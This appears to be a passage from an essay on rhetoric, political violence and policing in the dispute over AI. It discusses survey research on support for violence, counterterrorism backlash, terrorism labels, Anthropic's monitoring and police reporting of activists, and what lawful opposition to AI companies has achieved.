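Gary Marcus reported in April that people who most want AI to advance have also threatened critics. The same test applies to their language. Others can check the claim that "a year's delay would cost 60 million lives", for example by using Bostrom's models. "Anyone who delays AI is a murderer" is unacceptable for the same reason as the charge against executives.

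Mowshowitz also objects to people who want to jail campaigners for warning about extinction, which he equates with an implicit call for violence. The comparison goes a little too far, since a prosecution involves a judge and a defence lawyer, but he is right that jailing campaigners, like violence, would settle an argument by force. Someone else called for an end to "non-expert activism", which would exclude from the debate nearly everyone whose life AI will affect.

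Companies can increase the danger of violence through the way they talk about AI. According to *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. The researchers interviewed in elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico* name three likely motives for violence: a feeling that change is being imposed on the whole of society, the story of an existential threat, and a lack of accountability. These are expert opinions based on a handful of cases, and nobody has measured how much each motive matters.

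The point about inevitability is still persuasive. An executive who says nobody can stop AI is also telling opponents that voting and protesting are useless. That claim was strange in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training for weeks. Campaigners make a similar mistake when they say politicians will never act in time. Saying "This will happen unless Congress passes a law" is just as urgent and gives listeners something to do.

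Executives have also used the language that some of them now want others to tone down. Platformer notes that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2014 Elon Musk said, "We are summoning the demon". Newton finds it hard to see what Altman's request to "de-escalate the rhetoric" could mean if the danger is real. One answer is for executives and campaigners to keep comparing the risk to pandemics but avoid words like "demon".

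### How many people support violence

Mowshowitz may be too gloomy when he writes that polls no longer show large portions of the public firmly opposing political violence. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) reports four survey experiments with 4,904 people. Earlier surveys had put support for partisan violence at between 8% and 40%, with a median estimate of 18.5%. The new experiments described specific crimes and checked whether people had been paying attention, and the median estimate fell to 2.9%.

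Careless answers account for much of the gap. If a share d of the people surveyed click "yes" or "no" at random, and a share s of the others really support violence, the survey will record

d/2 + (1 − d) × s

If 20% of respondents click at random and true support is 2%, measured support will be 11.6%, nearly six times the true figure. The rarer an opinion is, the more such errors exaggerate it.

This is only partly reassuring, because 2.9% of American adults is more than seven million people. The experiments also predate the killing of the head of UnitedHealthcare in December 2024, which many people cheered online. But nearly everyone surveyed, including those who called an attack justified, wanted the police to charge the attacker.

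Exaggerated beliefs about the other side's violence can do harm. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink, Druckman and colleagues (2022) asked Democrats and Republicans how much the other party supported violence. Their guesses were about 3.5 to 5.5 times too high. Telling participants the real figures reduced their own support for violence by 34% and, in another experiment, their willingness to take part in it by 44%. Some of the effect on support remained about a month later.

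The experiments measured changes in survey answers, and people who commit attacks are so rare that a survey would hardly ever include one. Still, the results suggest that an inexpensive survey could help. Someone could ask safety campaigners and AI enthusiasts whether they support violence, ask each group to guess the other's answer, and publish the answers alongside the guesses. Until then, both sides should be wary of collections of the worst posts. Mowshowitz's article quotes eight people who taunt campaigners for being peaceful. He is right to condemn them, but readers could easily conclude that most enthusiasts talk this way.

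### When a crackdown leads to more attacks

Governments usually respond to political violence by imposing harsher consequences on those who commit it. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined six British measures between 1969 and 1992 and estimated whether the risk of a new attack rose or fell after each. It found more support for backlash than for deterrence. The only measure followed by a significant fall in attacks was Operation Motorman in 1972, when thousands of soldiers retook areas that paramilitaries had controlled.

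Internment without trial in Northern Ireland shows how a backlash can start. In August 1971 British soldiers detained hundreds of people on poor intelligence, including many who had nothing to do with violence. This gave their families and neighbours a new grievance and less reason to help the police.

In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) studied Israel's repressive and conciliatory actions towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004. The number of attacks either stayed the same or rose after repression, and generally fell after conciliation, though this varied by period. They argue that governments should increase the rewards for abstaining from violence as well as the penalties for committing it.

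Both results call for caution because governments tend to crack down when they expect trouble, so some of the later attacks might have happened anyway. The cases are also very different from attacks on AI developers. Paramilitaries in Northern Ireland and armed Palestinian groups had organisations, weapons and communities that sheltered them. The people who attacked two American homes in April 2026 apparently had none of these, and there is nobody to negotiate with.

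Friends and fellow campaigners are the people most likely to notice that someone is preparing an attack, and they will be less willing to call the police if the police already treat them as suspects. Police create this problem when they put everyone who speaks at a planning meeting on a list, not when they arrest someone for a firebombing. A company that makes concessions the week after an attack may seem to reward it. It can avoid this by answering its peaceful critics before there is any violence.

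### Terrorism labels

A terrorism label can help investigators because it brings in specialists and may reveal that separate attacks are connected. The police will need it if people who attack AI developers ever begin to coordinate. But the label becomes a problem when officials apply it to a movement or an opinion instead of an act.

In July 2025 the British government used terrorism law to ban Palestine Action, a group that had damaged military aircraft. By the end of the year police had arrested more than 2,000 people, most of them for holding signs supporting the group. A similar ban on an AI protest group that broke windows could turn people who only hold placards into terrorism suspects.

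In the United States, opponents of AI could get the label in a different way. Boguslaw reports in The American Prospect that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has urged the Trump administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure, as water and electricity already are. He fears that officials would then treat opponents as extremists or even terrorists. The designation alone wouldn't have that effect, and data centres do need protection from sabotage. But more than a dozen states have raised the penalties for trespassing on critical infrastructure, mostly after protests against pipelines. In a state with such a law, a blockade like Stop AI's could become a felony.

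Anthropic has reason to be wary of security labels, and its critics deserve the same protection from retaliation that a court gave the company. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from contracts after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?*, a Californian judge overturned the exclusion in August, holding that the government could not use national security to retaliate against a company that criticised it.

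### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

Boguslaw's report, published in September 2026, is mainly about how Anthropic keeps track of its opponents. He describes three practices that deserve different verdicts.

One security practice is following protests. In a podcast interview, an Anthropic security manager said that Samdesk, which sells risk alerts, had warned his team about an hour in advance that a protest had moved to an earlier time. The team took a visiting executive to the hotel's service entrance by another route. This seems harmless, since the protest went ahead, nobody had to push through an angry crowd, and following protests this way doesn't require keeping a file on any protester.

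Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal in July that it follows individuals' worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the threats to be tracked, alongside terrorism and crime. Boguslaw calls this approach "pre-crime".

Anthropic didn't answer his questions before publication, but it rejected the story afterwards. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera* reports that the company said it isn't building a predictive system to watch activists and never claimed to be. It described the work as ordinary physical security for its staff. It didn't dispute the wording of the advertisement, and said that activism is one of many kinds of risk that a security team watches.

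The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who repeatedly threatens employees should be on a company's list, and the danger to Anthropic's staff is real. But the security manager did tell the podcast that he wanted "proactive and predictive" methods, so Boguslaw didn't invent the idea. The advertisement is also a mistake, which Anthropic could easily correct by naming threats, stalking and violence, the things it says it cares about, and leaving out activism. It could also publish what gets a person onto the list and how long they stay there, and let outsiders inspect its files on critics, as it already invites evaluators to inspect its models.

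The last practice is reporting people to the police. A man told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The company told police he was going to kill everyone at Anthropic but refused to show them the messages, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. Police didn't arrest him, and he later said he had been joking. Common Dreams dates Anthropic's report to the police to the previous year, while Clubic says the man sent the messages on 14 August and Anthropic went to the police five days later.

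Anthropic was right to take this seriously, because the man mentioned a weapon and a named target. Its mistake was withholding the messages. An alarming summary without the exact words is unfair to the man and of little use to the police, who couldn't judge whether he was joking. There is a decent argument for making police get a warrant before they read anyone's chatbot conversations. But if Anthropic thought he was about to kill people, it should have handed over the relevant lines at once, and if it didn't think so, it shouldn't have told the police that he would. If Clubic is right about the five-day wait, neither case justifies it.

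Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for the company, which could face heavy liability if it kept quiet and someone died. He also expects AI companies to report more innocent people as they become more hated. That is a good reason to put the standard for reporting someone in writing now.

### What lawful opposition has achieved

People who are angry about AI will ask whether peaceful methods work. So far the results are real but mostly small.

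Coxon's resignation, which broke no law and needed no organisation, may have had the largest effect of any single act. Prospect's article is scornful of his claims but credits him, a junior researcher, with setting off a "frenzied debate and political scrambling".

Direct criticism has also got answers. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode is the campaigner to whose home OpenAI had a sheriff deliver a subpoena. After the attack on Altman, he wrote that everyone deserves to be safe at home with their family. In the autumn he published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought contradicted its stated concern about safety, including $500 billion in deals for computing power. Amodei replied at length, listing costly decisions that he thought reflected that concern. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, praises the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and wants more like it from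 everyone. The exchange didn't change what Anthropic was building, but Calvin got a much better response than the hunger strikers outside its office had the year before.

Criticism has won a modest concession from an AI company at least once. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press, and critics objected that it would override too much state law. Within days, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, promised to revise that part and make it clearer that states would keep an important role. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an improvement but still finds the bill unacceptable.

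Appealing to investors has achieved less. The Center for AI Safety and other signatories published their statement on 18 November, but Anthropic's shares still began trading the next day.

The record in state legislatures is mixed. California's SB 1047, which would have set safety standards for the most advanced AI companies, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it after OpenAI and others lobbied against it. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law the next year with Anthropic's support. It requires companies to disclose more about how they handle serious risks. OpenAI has since backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm, provided it published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

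Opponents of data centres have had more success, because a council can refuse a building permit. People who fear superintelligence have won disclosure rules, public answers and some redrafting, but no American law yet limits how powerful a model a company may train. The bill from Sanders and Casar would set such a limit. Its supporters can ask their representatives how they will vote on it, and campaign against those who won't answer.
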